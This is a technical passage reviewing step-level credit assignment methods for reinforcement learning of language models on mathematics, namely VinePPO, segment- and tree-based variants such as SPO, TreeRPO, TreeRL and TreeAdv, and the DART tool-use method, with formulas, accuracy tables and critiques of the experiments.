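If the prover is the policy itself, the progress term only rescales the average update. The combined reward becomes (1 + α)Q^π(s, a) − αV^π(s). The second term does not depend on the step, so it acts as a baseline and drops out of the average, leaving the ordinary update multiplied by 1 + α. Setlur and colleagues use this argument to predict smaller gains for VinePPO, whose advantages come from the current policy. But the argument assumes exact values and covers only the average update, while VinePPO uses its continuations to reduce the noise around that average.

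## Computing step advantages during PPO training

The process reward models of the last two sections learn from continuations sampled in advance, so their scores go out of date as the policy changes. VinePPO avoids this by sampling new continuations from the current policy at every iteration. It computes PPO's advantages from the success rates of these continuations instead of from a critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues released the method in 2024 and presented it at ICML in 2025.

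### The VinePPO algorithm

One training iteration goes as follows:

1. The policy writes eight responses to each of 64 problems, and a program grades the 512 final answers.
2. The program splits each response into steps.
3. The policy writes K = 9 continuations from the prompt and from the end of every step except the last. The average grade at each of these points is the estimated value there.
4. The program subtracts the estimate before each step from the estimate after it.
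5. Every token in a step gets the result as its weight.
6. PPO updates the policy on the 512 original responses, and the program discards the continuations.

For a response with T steps, let s₀ be the prompt and s_t the partial solution after step t. The advantage of step t is

$$\hat A_t=\begin{cases}\hat V(s_t)-\hat V(s_{t-1}) & t<T\\ R-\hat V(s_{T-1}) & t=T.\end{cases}$$

The last step needs no continuations because the program has already graded the finished response. Assigning credit to the steps of the four-step divisor solution therefore takes 36 continuations. If every response had eight steps, one iteration would take about 37,000.

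The same subtraction would work for single tokens, but it would need continuations at every token, so Kazemnejad and colleagues use steps to save compute. They leave the continuations out of the update because a continuation has a final grade but no value estimates for its intermediate steps. The estimated gradient is right on average for any K, as shown earlier, so increasing K only reduces noise and uses more compute.

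Many steps have an estimated advantage of exactly zero, usually because all nine continuations succeed both before and after the step, or all fail. VinePPO leaves the tokens of these steps out of the loss. One of the paper's example problems asks for a/b when (2 − 7i)(a + bi) is purely imaginary. The estimated value is 0.4 until the model expands the product and 1.0 from then on. Only the expansion gets credit, and the other four lines of the solution have no effect on the update.

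This formula is easy to confuse with the final reward minus the estimated value before the step. The paper's diagram can be read that way because it labels the estimates as baselines and shows them beside the baselines of GRPO and PPO. The two formulas agree on average but not for a single response. With exact values, reward minus value would credit the four steps of the correct divisor solution with 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, while the difference of values credits them with 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.1.

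### Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH

The experiments used two base models trained on mathematical text, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B. Kazemnejad and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on the worked solutions in the training set of GSM8K or MATH, then started every method from the resulting model. Each method trained on 64 responses per question, eight in each of eight passes through the data. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

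Three of the baselines, RLOO, RestEM and DPO+, give every step of a response the same credit. RLOO is close to GRPO, but it subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. RestEM repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its own correct responses. DPO+ adds a term to DPO that stops the probability of the correct response from falling.

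| Method | RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.3% | 15.5% | 69.6% | 32.8% |
| RestEM | 42.8% | 17.3% | 72.0% | 34.9% |
| DPO+ | 46.4% | 19.2% | 74.4% | 37.6% |
| RLOO | 44.5% | 17.3% | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| GRPO | 44.6% | 17.8% | 74.8% | 36.4% |
| PPO | 50.1% | 18.1% | 78.9% | 42.8% |
| VinePPO | 53.4% | 23.0% | 80.1% | 46.0% |

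VinePPO is ahead in all four columns, by 1.2 to 4.9 points over PPO and by 5.2 to 9.6 points over GRPO. The lead over PPO is more trustworthy because Kazemnejad and colleagues searched widely for good PPO settings and then ran VinePPO with the same settings, so any bias should favour PPO. They also started GRPO and RLOO from PPO's settings but tuned only the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a fuller search might have narrowed VinePPO's lead over them.

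Each accuracy is an average over 16 rounds of sampled test answers. Averaging removes most of the variation from sampling but none of the variation between training runs, which could easily explain the 1.2-point lead for the 7B model on GSM8K. The pattern across all four columns is less likely to be due to chance.

Equal numbers of responses also don't mean equal compute. The 64 responses per question exclude the continuations, which for VinePPO greatly outnumber the responses.

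VinePPO also reached higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy. Kazemnejad and colleagues conclude that better credit assignment helps the model learn more general lessons from each problem. The difference could also arise because VinePPO reaches a given training accuracy in fewer updates, so the policy has trained on each problem fewer times and had less opportunity to memorise it. The comparison doesn't separate the two explanations, but under either one the higher test accuracy would be useful when hard problems with known answers are scarce.

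At the same KL divergence from the starting model, VinePPO was again more accurate than PPO. As the researchers suggest, leaving out steps with zero advantage probably contributes to this, because the tokens in those steps no longer push the policy in random directions. VinePPO also handled higher sampling temperatures better than PPO. In runs covering the first third of training for the 7B model on MATH, VinePPO learned faster at temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0 than at 0.6, while PPO did not benefit from the higher temperatures and diverged at 1.0.

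### More continuations and slower updates

To measure the effect of K, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B with one, three and nine continuations per partial solution.

| RhoMath 1.1B | PPO | VinePPO, K = 1 | VinePPO, K = 3 | VinePPO, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50.1% | 50.1% | 51.9% | 53.4% |
| MATH | 18.1% | 19.9% | 21.2% | 23.0% |

Each tripling of K added between 1.3 and 1.8 points. The gains show no sign of levelling off at K = 9, so a larger K might have done better. On MATH, K = 9 also took the fewest hours to train of the three settings, because its updates were slower but improved the model enough to more than make up for it.

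These updates are much slower than PPO's. The table gives the average time per update on MATH, followed by the savings in reaching PPO's best accuracy.

| Model and hardware | PPO | VinePPO | Slowdown per update | Fewer updates to PPO's peak | Less time to PPO's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, 4 A100 GPUs | 80 s | 380 s | 4.8 times | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, 8 H100 GPUs | 312 s | 583 s | 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

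The figures for the 7B model are consistent, since 2.8 divided by 1.9 is about 1.5, but those for the 1.1B model are not. Nine times fewer updates, each 4.8 times slower, would cut the time by a factor of about 1.9, not 3.0. The early VinePPO updates may have been faster than average, but they would have had to take about 240 seconds each to give a factor of 3.0.

PPO was also a weak baseline for the 1.1B model. It improved that model by only 2.6 points on MATH and finished below DPO+, so its result was easier for VinePPO to match. PPO improved the 7B model by 10 points, so the factor of 1.51 better indicates how much time VinePPO saves compared with a successful PPO run. On GSM8K, where responses are shorter and continuations therefore take less compute, VinePPO reached the 7B model's PPO peak 2.2 times faster.

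VinePPO offsets part of the slowdown because it has no critic to run or train. In PPO, the critic and its optimiser take an extra 112 GB of GPU memory for a 7B model. VinePPO also samples the continuations with software built for fast text generation, at up to 30,000 tokens per second on the eight H100s.

### How PPO's critic went wrong

Kazemnejad and colleagues also checked the critic's predictions against their 256-continuation reference values. The main results are for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH.

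The average error was 0.03 for VinePPO and 0.11 for the critic. The critic sometimes gave a high value to a partial solution that almost never led to a correct answer, or a low value to one that nearly always did. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the reference started low and rose to about 65% during training.

The critic's errors also grew as the solution progressed, whereas VinePPO's shrank. The researchers suspect that the critic partly memorises, since early steps resemble text it has trained on, while later steps vary more and require it to generalise. Training reduced the critic's average error, which reached about 0.3 at some points in the solution around update 60 but was no higher than about 0.1 by update 960.

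In the test most damaging to the critic, the policy wrote five possible next steps from the same partial solution, and the researchers checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. The critic stayed near the 20% accuracy of random guessing for most of training and improved only slightly, while VinePPO's highest estimate usually went to the best step.

This critic was well trained by the standard measure. Its explained variance, the share of the variation in values that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. The two results are compatible because much of that variation is the difference between easy and hard problems. A critic whose predictions depended only on a problem's difficulty, and not on the steps, could score fairly well. RLOO's baseline also ignores the steps, since it is a single number for the whole response, and its average error was 0.18. The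 critic's average error of 0.11 is only about 40% lower.

Five next steps from the same partial solution often have similar values. If the best has a value of 0.60 and another has 0.55, an error of 0.11 can easily reverse their order. Nine continuations couldn't reliably separate those two either, so VinePPO's success suggests that the test included many larger differences. The scoring of ties could also have helped VinePPO, because averages of nine grades are often exactly equal, particularly at 0 and 1, while a critic's predictions almost never are.

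### Whether better value estimates explain the gain

Kazemnejad and colleagues treat the value estimates as the only difference between their PPO and VinePPO runs, and they attribute the accuracy gap to the critic's failures. The formula for the advantage changed as well. Their PPO baseline used λ = 1, so each token's weight was the final reward minus the critic's prediction before that token:

$$\hat A^{\text{PPO}} = R-\hat V_{\text{critic}}(s).$$

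The critic only supplies a baseline in this formula. *Le Critique* (2026) notes that an imperfect baseline makes the gradient noisier without biasing it. The critic's systematic errors therefore did not push PPO towards the wrong steps, apart from any effect of clipping. The evidence about a step's quality came from the final reward, and PPO did not use the critic to compare possible next steps.

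Even with a perfect critic, PPO would assign credit poorly within a single response, as the divisor solution showed. With λ = 1, the weights of neighbouring tokens differ only by the change in value between them. A good step raises the value, which lowers PPO's weight on the tokens that follow. The good step gets no more weight than the step before it.

*OPPO* (2026) describes credit assignment as dividing a fixed budget, the final reward minus the value of the prompt, among the tokens of a response. In the divisor solution, that budget is 0.6. The step advantages from VinePPO's formula add up to 0.6, while the four weights computed as reward minus value add up to 1.4. The excess averages out across responses but still adds noise.

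We can calculate how much noise each change removes by considering a step with no effect, where the value is V before and after the step and the correct credit is zero. If the credit is the reward minus the baseline value, its mean squared error is V(1 − V) + e², where e is the baseline's error. If the credit is VinePPO's difference between two value estimates, each averaged over K rollouts, its mean squared error is 2V(1 − V)/K.

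| Credit for a step with no effect | Error when V = 0.5 | Error when V = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus critic's value, critic off by 0.11 | 0.262 | 0.102 |
| Reward minus exact value | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| Reward minus the average of 9 continuations | 0.278 | 0.100 |
| Difference of two estimates, K = 1 | 0.500 | 0.180 |
| Difference of two estimates, K = 3 | 0.167 | 0.060 |
| Difference of two estimates, K = 9 | 0.056 | 0.020 |

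At V = 0.5, a perfect critic would reduce PPO's error only from 0.262 to 0.250, while VinePPO reduces it to 0.056. Nearly all of VinePPO's reduction comes from the new formula, which evaluates a step using the average of nine outcomes instead of the response's single outcome. If used only as a baseline, nine continuations would be slightly less accurate than the critic here, because their standard error of 0.17 exceeds the critic's error of 0.11.

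The critic's failure at ranking steps probably still reduced PPO's accuracy indirectly, by ruling out a better use of its predictions. With λ = 0, PPO could compute advantages from differences between the critic's values, without any continuations. This formula is less noisy, but it depends entirely on the critic's ability to tell one step from another, which the critic largely lacks. The search over PPO's settings included λ and selected 1. A lower λ might have been worthwhile with a critic that could rank steps.

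The experiment with different values of K is cleaner evidence that accurate estimates help, because the formula stays the same. Increasing K from one continuation to nine raised accuracy by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 3.1 on MATH. These gains equal VinePPO's entire lead over PPO on GSM8K and about two thirds of its lead on MATH.

With one rollout per state (K = 1), VinePPO's credit for a step with no effect is about twice as noisy as PPO's, yet VinePPO matched PPO on GSM8K and beat it by 1.8 points on MATH. This may be partly because PPO's errors are correlated across tokens. The same final reward enters the weight of every token, so a slip in the last line lowers the weight of everything before it. VinePPO's errors mostly cancel between neighbouring steps. With K = 1, VinePPO also leaves out every step where the continuation from before the step and the one from after it had the same outcome,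 whereas PPO updates on every step. The 1.8-point difference could also be partly due to random variation between training runs.

The comparison shows that VinePPO's whole change to credit assignment works better than PPO with λ = 1, but not that inaccurate baselines were the reason PPO did worse. Two further runs would settle most of that question. One would use VinePPO's continuations as the baseline in PPO's formula, and the other would use PPO's critic in VinePPO's formula.

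The RLOO results support a more favorable view of the critic. With λ = 1, PPO and RLOO both start from the final reward and differ mainly in the baseline they subtract. PPO was more accurate in all four columns, by 0.8 to 6.0 points. In three of them, accuracy rose more from RLOO to PPO than from PPO to VinePPO. For DeepSeekMath on MATH, for example, the gains were 6.0 and 3.2 points.

A baseline that changes as the solution progresses is useful even if it is crude. Once the divisor solution reaches a value of 0.9, success is almost certain, so PPO gives the remaining steps of a correct solution a weight of about 0.1, whereas RLOO would give them about 0.6. PPO was tuned more than RLOO, which may explain some of its lead. But an ordinary critic seems to provide a good part of VinePPO's gain over whole-response credit without sampling any continuations.

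### An independent test on graph search

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) implemented VinePPO themselves and tested it on a task outside mathematics. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph, where several paths lead out from a central node, and must give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with K = 3 and compared VinePPO with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

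On small graphs with three paths of three nodes, the untrained model succeeded about 20% of the time. Both methods learned the task, and VinePPO needed fewer iterations, as in the original paper. But each VinePPO iteration took about five times as long, so the lower iteration count is not evidence that it saved time.

On larger graphs, with ten paths of ten nodes, the model never found the right path. Every continuation failed too, so all estimated values and step advantages were zero. Prakash and Buvanesh increased the number of continuations and trained about five times longer than with Dr. GRPO, but the model still learned nothing with VinePPO.

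Prakash and Buvanesh also tried the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues, without success. They used separate prover models that solved 65% and 85% of the large graphs. About half or more of the step advantages were then nonzero, but the policy often degenerated into repeating characters, which they blame on a poor match between the provers and the policy. Training succeeded when they mixed in graphs with five paths of five nodes and rewarded only final answers. The model learned the easier task first and eventually solved the large graphs as well.

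Kazemnejad and colleagues worked in much more favourable conditions, because their models already solved 15% to 70% of the test problems before reinforcement learning began. Their models are also old and weak by current standards. DeepSeekMath 7B reached 46.0% on MATH with VinePPO, compared with 83.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. A method that improves a model from 33% to 46% may not help as much with a model that already solves most of the problems.

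Response length is a more serious limit. VinePPO's responses had at most 1,024 tokens, while current reasoning models often write many times more. If steps stay the same length, doubling the length of a response doubles both the number of partial solutions to evaluate and the average length of a continuation, so the number of sampled tokens roughly quadruples. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, which suggests that Monte Carlo value estimates could be more useful for longer responses, even though they require more compute.

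## Longer segments and branching trees

VinePPO samples new continuations after every line of a response and discards them once it has averaged their grades. This takes a lot of compute when responses are long. One way to save compute is to estimate the value at fewer points, which means assigning credit to longer segments of text. Another is to train on the continuations too, so that the responses to a question form a tree with shared openings. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Segment Policy Optimization*. Their SPO-chain method uses longer segments and is meant for short responses, while SPO-tree builds a tree for long ones.

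### Cutting at uncertain tokens

The value of a partial solution can change only where the policy could have generated different tokens. If every token in a line has a probability near 1, almost all continuations sampled from before the line reproduce it, so the values before and after it are nearly equal. VinePPO still samples nine continuations to estimate that difference.

By default, SPO-chain ends a segment after every five cutpoints, even mid-sentence. A cutpoint is a token that had a probability below 0.9 when the policy sampled it. As in VinePPO, the credit for a segment is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it, and each estimate averages over K = 9 continuations.

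In one of the paper's examples, a woman sells 600 pine trees and 24 maples. The model multiplies the price of a maple by 600 instead of 24, and the 6 is a cutpoint. In the next line it multiplies the price of a pine by 24, assigning every token a probability above 0.9. The second mistake was almost inevitable after the first, so sampling around it reveals little.

On GSM8K, RhoMath 1.1B reached 56.7% accuracy with SPO-chain. Kazemnejad and colleagues had reported 53.4% for the same model with VinePPO and 50.1% with PPO, and Guo and colleagues got 45.7% when they trained it with GRPO. With DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, SPO-chain roughly matched VinePPO while estimating values at far fewer points.

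Ending a segment after every five cutpoints was much better than after every 100, but shortening the interval to two helped only slightly more. Cutting each response into three equal parts took more sampling than the five-cutpoint rule, so a typical GSM8K response must contain fewer than about 15 cutpoints, and an interval of 100 probably amounts to whole-response credit. The five-cutpoint rule was also more accurate than splitting responses into equal parts or at line breaks, and it used the least sampling of the three.

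### The effect of the token mask

SPO also assigns the segment's credit only to cutpoints and masks all other tokens out of the policy-gradient term. The mask doesn't need value estimates, so Guo and colleagues could add it to GRPO as well.

| RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K | Update on all tokens | Update on cutpoints only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO-chain | 55.0% | 56.7% |

SPO-chain leads GRPO by 11 points, but the mask alone raises GRPO by 7.9. Segment-level credit adds 9.3 points without the mask and only 3.1 with it. The two changes evidently fix some of the same problem, so the lead can't be divided cleanly between them. VinePPO has no such mask, so it is fairer to compare its 53.4% with the 55.0% that SPO-chain scores without the mask.

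Guo and colleagues suggest that the mask directs credit to the tokens most likely to change the outcome, and that leaving out near-certain tokens may reduce overfitting. They did not test these explanations separately.

The mask also stops errors in the baseline from cancelling. They normally cancel because the policy updates on whichever token it samples, but the mask skips the likely token and keeps the unlikely one. Suppose the divisor solution has reached a value of 0.9, the group's mean reward is 0.4, and the policy chooses between two equally good words with probabilities of 95% and 5%. Under GRPO, both words get an average credit of 0.5 before scaling, and their effects cancel. With the mask, only the rare word gets that credit, so training makes it more likely even though it is no better than the other. This might have helped, since the number of distinct responses fell steadily in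 the unmasked GRPO run, but that is a guess.

### Turning continuations into training data

SPO-tree starts by sampling several first segments from the prompt. It then samples several next segments from the end of each one, and so on until the last layer, where every branch runs to a final answer. A node n is one segment together with everything before it. A leaf is a finished response with grade R. Values pass upward from the leaves:

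$$\hat V(n)=\begin{cases}R & \text{if } n \text{ is a leaf}\\[2pt] \text{mean of } \hat V \text{ over the children of } n & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The credit for a segment compares it with its siblings, the segments that continue the same partial solution:

$$\hat A(n) = \hat V(n) - \text{mean of } \hat V \text{ over the siblings of } n.$$

In the published algorithm, this mean includes n itself, so it equals the estimated value of the parent node. Guo and colleagues also tried dividing by the siblings' standard deviation, but that worked slightly worse.

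Here is a two-level tree for the divisor problem, with three openings and three endings per opening. The average over all nine leaves is 0.33.

| Opening | Grades of its endings | Value | Credit for the opening | Credit for a correct ending | Credit for a wrong ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce to divisors of 60 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| Restate the question | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
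| List all divisors of 360 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.33 | – | 0 |

Whole-response credit, without GRPO's scaling, would give 0.67 to every token of the three correct responses and −0.33 to every token of the six wrong ones. The tree gives the useful reduction 0.33 even in the response that turned out wrong, and assigns the negative credit to the ending. The opening and ending credits still add up to the whole-response credit for every response. Segments with zero credit, such as the three endings in the last row, drop out of the update.

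The experiments used three layers with six branches at each node, so each question produced up to 216 responses. Segments in the first two layers were 30 tokens long on GSM8K and 600 on MATH. Training on all the responses at once could make the model overfit to a few questions, so Guo and colleagues spread each tree over eight iterations, using at most 32 responses per question in each. The drawback is that many of the responses come from a slightly outdated policy.

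### A lead that shrinks with more room

The test on long responses started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which writes lengthy reasoning. Training limited the context (prompt and response together) to about 2,000 tokens at first and then to about 4,000. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 after both stages.

| Context limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree | Lead of SPO-tree |
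|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% | 11.6 points |
| 4K | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% | 7.6 points |
| 32K | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% | 0.8 points |

SPO-tree's lead at 32K is four problems out of 500. The training therefore mostly taught the model to finish within a tight limit, and there is little sign that the model can solve more problems when the limit is looser. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, SPO-tree solved two more than GRPO at 2K and the same number at 4K and 32K.

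Scores at short limits also depend heavily on the limit used in training. Other researchers trained DeepScaleR from the same starting point with GRPO, using more data and limits of 8K to 24K. It scored 87.8% at 32K but only 53.8% at 2K.

Even the 11.6-point lead doesn't isolate the tree's effect, because SPO-tree used the token mask and GRPO did not. Adding the mask to GRPO raised its score on GSM8K by 7.9 points. A masked GRPO run on MATH would have shown how much of the lead remains when both methods use the mask.

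### TreeRPO, TreeRL and TreeAdv

Three other methods train on trees of responses to mathematics problems. *TreeRPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) branches at fixed lengths, as SPO-tree does. Each node has eight branches of up to 384 tokens, and the tree has up to three layers. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *TreeAdv* (Cao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) instead branch where the policy was uncertain.

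TreeRL (Hou et al.) starts with six complete responses. In each one, it branches at the two tokens to which the policy gave the lowest probability, generating two new endings from each point. This produces 30 responses with roughly as many generated tokens as 16 independent ones. TreeAdv splits 16 responses among four trees and branches where the entropy of the next-token distribution exceeds a threshold.

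The credit formulas also differ. Here μ is the average value among a node's siblings, "root" is the average over all responses to the question, σ is the standard deviation of their rewards, and ℓ(n) is the number of leaves below node n:

$$\text{TreeRPO: } \frac{\hat V(n)-\mu}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

$$\text{TreeRL: } \frac{\big(\hat V(n)-\hat V(\text{root})\big)+\big(\hat V(n)-\hat V(\text{parent})\big)}{\sqrt{\ell(n)}}$$

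$$\text{TreeAdv: } \frac{\hat V(n)-\hat V(\text{root})}{\sigma}$$

Applied to the small divisor tree, they give the following credits. The overall scale matters little, so the useful comparison is within each row.

| Method | Reduction to 60 | Its correct endings | Its wrong ending | Listing all divisors | Its endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO-tree | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.67 | −0.33 | 0 |
| TreeRPO | 1.50 | 1.50 | −3.00 | −1.50 | 0 |
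| TreeRL | 0.38 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.38 | −0.33 |
| TreeAdv | 0.71 | 1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

TreeAdv changes GRPO's credit only for text that several responses share. An ending that belongs to a single response keeps its whole-response credit from GRPO, so the three endings after the bad opening get as much blame as the opening. TreeRL is a compromise between this approach and the sibling comparison.

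TreeRPO's unusual divisor prevents small differences from becoming large weights. GRPO's formula would turn sibling values of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 into weights of −1 and +1, the same as for 0, 0, 1 and 1. TreeRPO gives weights of ±0.04 for the first set and ±2 for the second.

The next table compares average accuracy after training on trees and on independent responses.

| Method and starting model | Independent responses | Tree | Benchmarks where the tree lost |
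|---|---|---|---|
| TreeRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.6% | 35.5% | None of 4 |
| TreeRL, Qwen2.5-14B | 41.6% | 44.5% | None of 6 |
| TreeRL, GLM4-9B | 27.2% | 29.3% | Omni-MATH, LiveCodeBench |
| TreeRL, R1-distilled Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 65.8% | AMC |
| TreeAdv, Qwen3-8B-Base | 31.0% | 31.7% | AIME 2024, HMMT, MATH500, Omni-MATH |
| TreeAdv, Qwen3-8B without thinking mode | 46.2% | 49.4% | GPQA, Omni-MATH |
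| TreeAdv, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 48.7% | 51.5% | OlymMATH-Easy |

All seven averages favour the tree, by 0.7 to 3.1 points, but TreeRPO could generate up to 512 responses per question, while its GRPO baseline generated eight. If every branch ran to its full length, the tree would use about 24 times as many tokens as the baseline.

TreeAdv's comparison is fairer in this respect, because both methods had 16 responses per question. TreeAdv had the higher average in all 12 such comparisons that Cao and colleagues ran, some of which used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits updates using the probability of the whole response. However, Cao and colleagues used the test benchmarks to choose the best checkpoint of each run, and some averages depend on one small benchmark. For Qwen3-8B-Base, six points on OlymMATH-Hard account for nearly the entire lead. The 3.1-point lead is also uncertain, because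 the GRPO scores behind it are identical to those listed in another table for a different method, DAPO.

TreeRL had 30 responses to train on, while the baseline of independent responses had 16. When Hou and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 30, the average for Qwen2.5-14B fell from 44.5% to about 41.3%, slightly below the baseline's 41.6%. Most of TreeRL's gain therefore seems to come from getting more training data out of the same number of generated tokens. Responses from one tree overlap, so 16 of them are less varied than 16 independent ones, which could have hidden some benefit from better credit. Removing the comparison with the parent node lowered the score by 1.3 points, which suggests that step-level credit contributes something.

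Other researchers have had less success reproducing these gains. In the TreeAdv paper, TreeRL barely improved two instruction-tuned models, though GRPO raised one of them by 17 points under the same general settings. A gap that large could mean the settings suited TreeRL poorly. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted TreeRPO and TreeRL to a model that answers questions by searching documents, using the same number of leaves for every method. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 57.0 for GRPO, 56.5 for TreeRPO and 57.6 for TreeRL.

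### Larger trees with the same amount of training

A bigger tree usually provides both better value estimates and more training data. Guo and colleagues compared trees with four, six and eight branches per node on GSM8K and found little difference for the same training time. Smaller trees did better early in training and larger ones did better later, but the number of training examples per iteration also changed with tree size.

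Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*. Their method, DART, teaches a reasoning model to run Python code while it thinks. It inserts a hint, such as the opening of a code block, at an uncertain point and lets the model continue. It computes credit with TreeRL's formula, without the square root. The standard tree has eight leaves, but to separate the effects they built trees with 15, computed credit from all 15, and trained on eight chosen at random.

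The table shows accuracy with one attempt per problem for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. The last two rows are separate tests with the standard tree size.

| Variant | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tree, 8 leaves | 73.5% | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| 15 leaves, training on 8 | 73.6% | 66.8% | 66.2% |
| Whole-response credit | 70.6% | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| Branching at random points | 66.8% | 60.3% | 61.2% |

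The larger tree raised average accuracy by 0.3 points but lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. Li and colleagues report higher pass rates on all three benchmarks, but this holds only for the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts. Replacing tree credit with whole-response credit lowered scores by about 3 points, and branching at random lowered them by almost 6.

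In this setting, having step-level credit at all mattered much more than making it more precise. However, the experiment tested only a small gain in precision, since going from 8 to 15 leaves reduces sampling error by only about 27%. VinePPO gained about 3 points from a much larger increase, raising K from one to nine. Because DART inserts hints, its leaves are also not ordinary continuations from the policy, so the result may not carry over to plain mathematical reasoning.

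### Choosing where to branch

Other methods besides DART also did better by branching at uncertain points. TreeRL's starting model had a 56.9% chance of producing at least one correct response to an Omni-MATH problem when it branched at unlikely tokens, compared with 54.8% when it branched at random and 52.4% when it generated 16 independent responses. The branching points were often mathematical symbols or words such as "Since", "But" and "wait". TreeAdv's accuracy stopped improving earlier when it branched at paragraph breaks instead, and random branching lowered CARL's F1 by 2.2 points.

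Shen and colleagues also tested the underlying assumption on their search agent. They resampled the action at each of 294 states, then completed the task without further randomness. At more than half of the states, the choice of action barely affected the outcome, while at about 10% it mattered a great deal. The influential states had higher entropy on average.

Uncertainty is only a rough guide to where to branch, though. A policy may be uncertain between "so" and "therefore" without any effect on the answer, and TreeAdv needs a list of formatting tokens at which it never branches. Confident mistakes are a more serious problem. If the policy almost always factors 60 incorrectly, a method that branches where the policy is uncertain will not branch there and will rarely, if ever, sample the correct alternative. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend supervised training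 first for models that are weak at the task.

The best number of trees also depends on the model. With 16 responses per question, Cao and colleagues got the best results with one tree for an instruction-tuned model and four for a base model. Using more trees explores more ways to begin a response but makes comparisons between continuations less close.

### Statistical costs of sharing text

Leaves that share text are less informative than independent continuations. *Reason in Chains, Learn in Trees* (2026) shows that averaging k responses through a node divides the variance by k if they are independent after that node. In a tree that branches again further down, they are not. If a node has b children and each child has m independent leaves, the variance of its estimated value is

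$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}[V(\text{child})]}{b}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[V(\text{child})(1-V(\text{child}))]}{bm}.$$

Adding leaves under each child reduces the error in estimating that child's value, but not the error from sampling only a few children. In SPO-tree, a first-layer node has six children with six leaves each. If the node's value is 0.5 and each child's value is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the standard error of the node's estimate is 0.14. With 36 independent continuations it would be 0.08, so the 36 leaves give about the same precision as 13 independent continuations.

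Later nodes have fewer leaves. A second-layer node in the same tree has six, which gives a standard error of 0.20 at a value of 0.5, and each last-layer segment has only its own grade. Guo and colleagues argue that this suits reasoning because the outcome is less certain early on. But with a limit of 4,096 tokens and two earlier layers of 600 tokens each, the last segment can cover more than two thirds of the response, and all of its cutpoints share one credit.

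*GraphPO* (2026) addresses the shortage of leaves by merging partial solutions it classifies as equivalent and pooling their results. This reduces variance as long as the merged partial solutions have similar values.

Unequal branching can also bias the value estimates. TreeRL averages all the leaves below a node, so a child with more leaves counts for more. Suppose the policy is equally likely to take either of two steps, whose values are 0.8 and 0.2. If the tree has five leaves under the first and one under the second, the pooled estimate averages 0.7 instead of the true 0.5. Shen and colleagues show that giving each child's estimate equal weight, as SPO-tree also does, avoids this error if the children are independent samples from the policy.

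TreeRL also breaks that condition through its choice of branching points. It branches at tokens to which the policy gave a low probability, and adds two new samples at each. A token with a probability of 5% therefore accounts for a third of the branches, and its outcome has far too much influence on the parent's estimated value.

The baseline for a step should be V(before), the value of the partial solution it continues. The siblings' average only estimates this value, and including the step itself in the average shrinks its expected credit, to 5/6 of the true advantage when the average covers six steps and to 2/3 when it covers three. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, leave the step out of its own baseline and prove that the resulting credit is right on average.

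They also calculate how much noise a sibling baseline removes. Suppose 37.5% of partial solutions at some point in the divisor problem have a value of 0.9 and the rest have a value of 0.1, so the prompt's value is still 0.4. With four responses from the prompt, the variance of whole-response credit is 0.32. With four continuations from the same partial solution, the variance is 0.12 on average, because differences between partial solutions no longer affect the comparison.

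Comparing siblings cannot evaluate the text they share, because that text has to be compared with other openings. He and colleagues pass some of the credit at a branching point back to earlier steps, but this credit averages zero whatever those steps were, so it adds noise without helping to distinguish good openings from bad ones.

A baseline taken over all responses to the question, like TreeAdv's, can differ greatly from V(before), which brings back some of the noise that step-level credit is supposed to remove. The siblings' average can also be noisy when there are few branches. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore adds credit from comparisons within a tree to credit from comparisons across all trees for the same question.

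## A single cut in each long response

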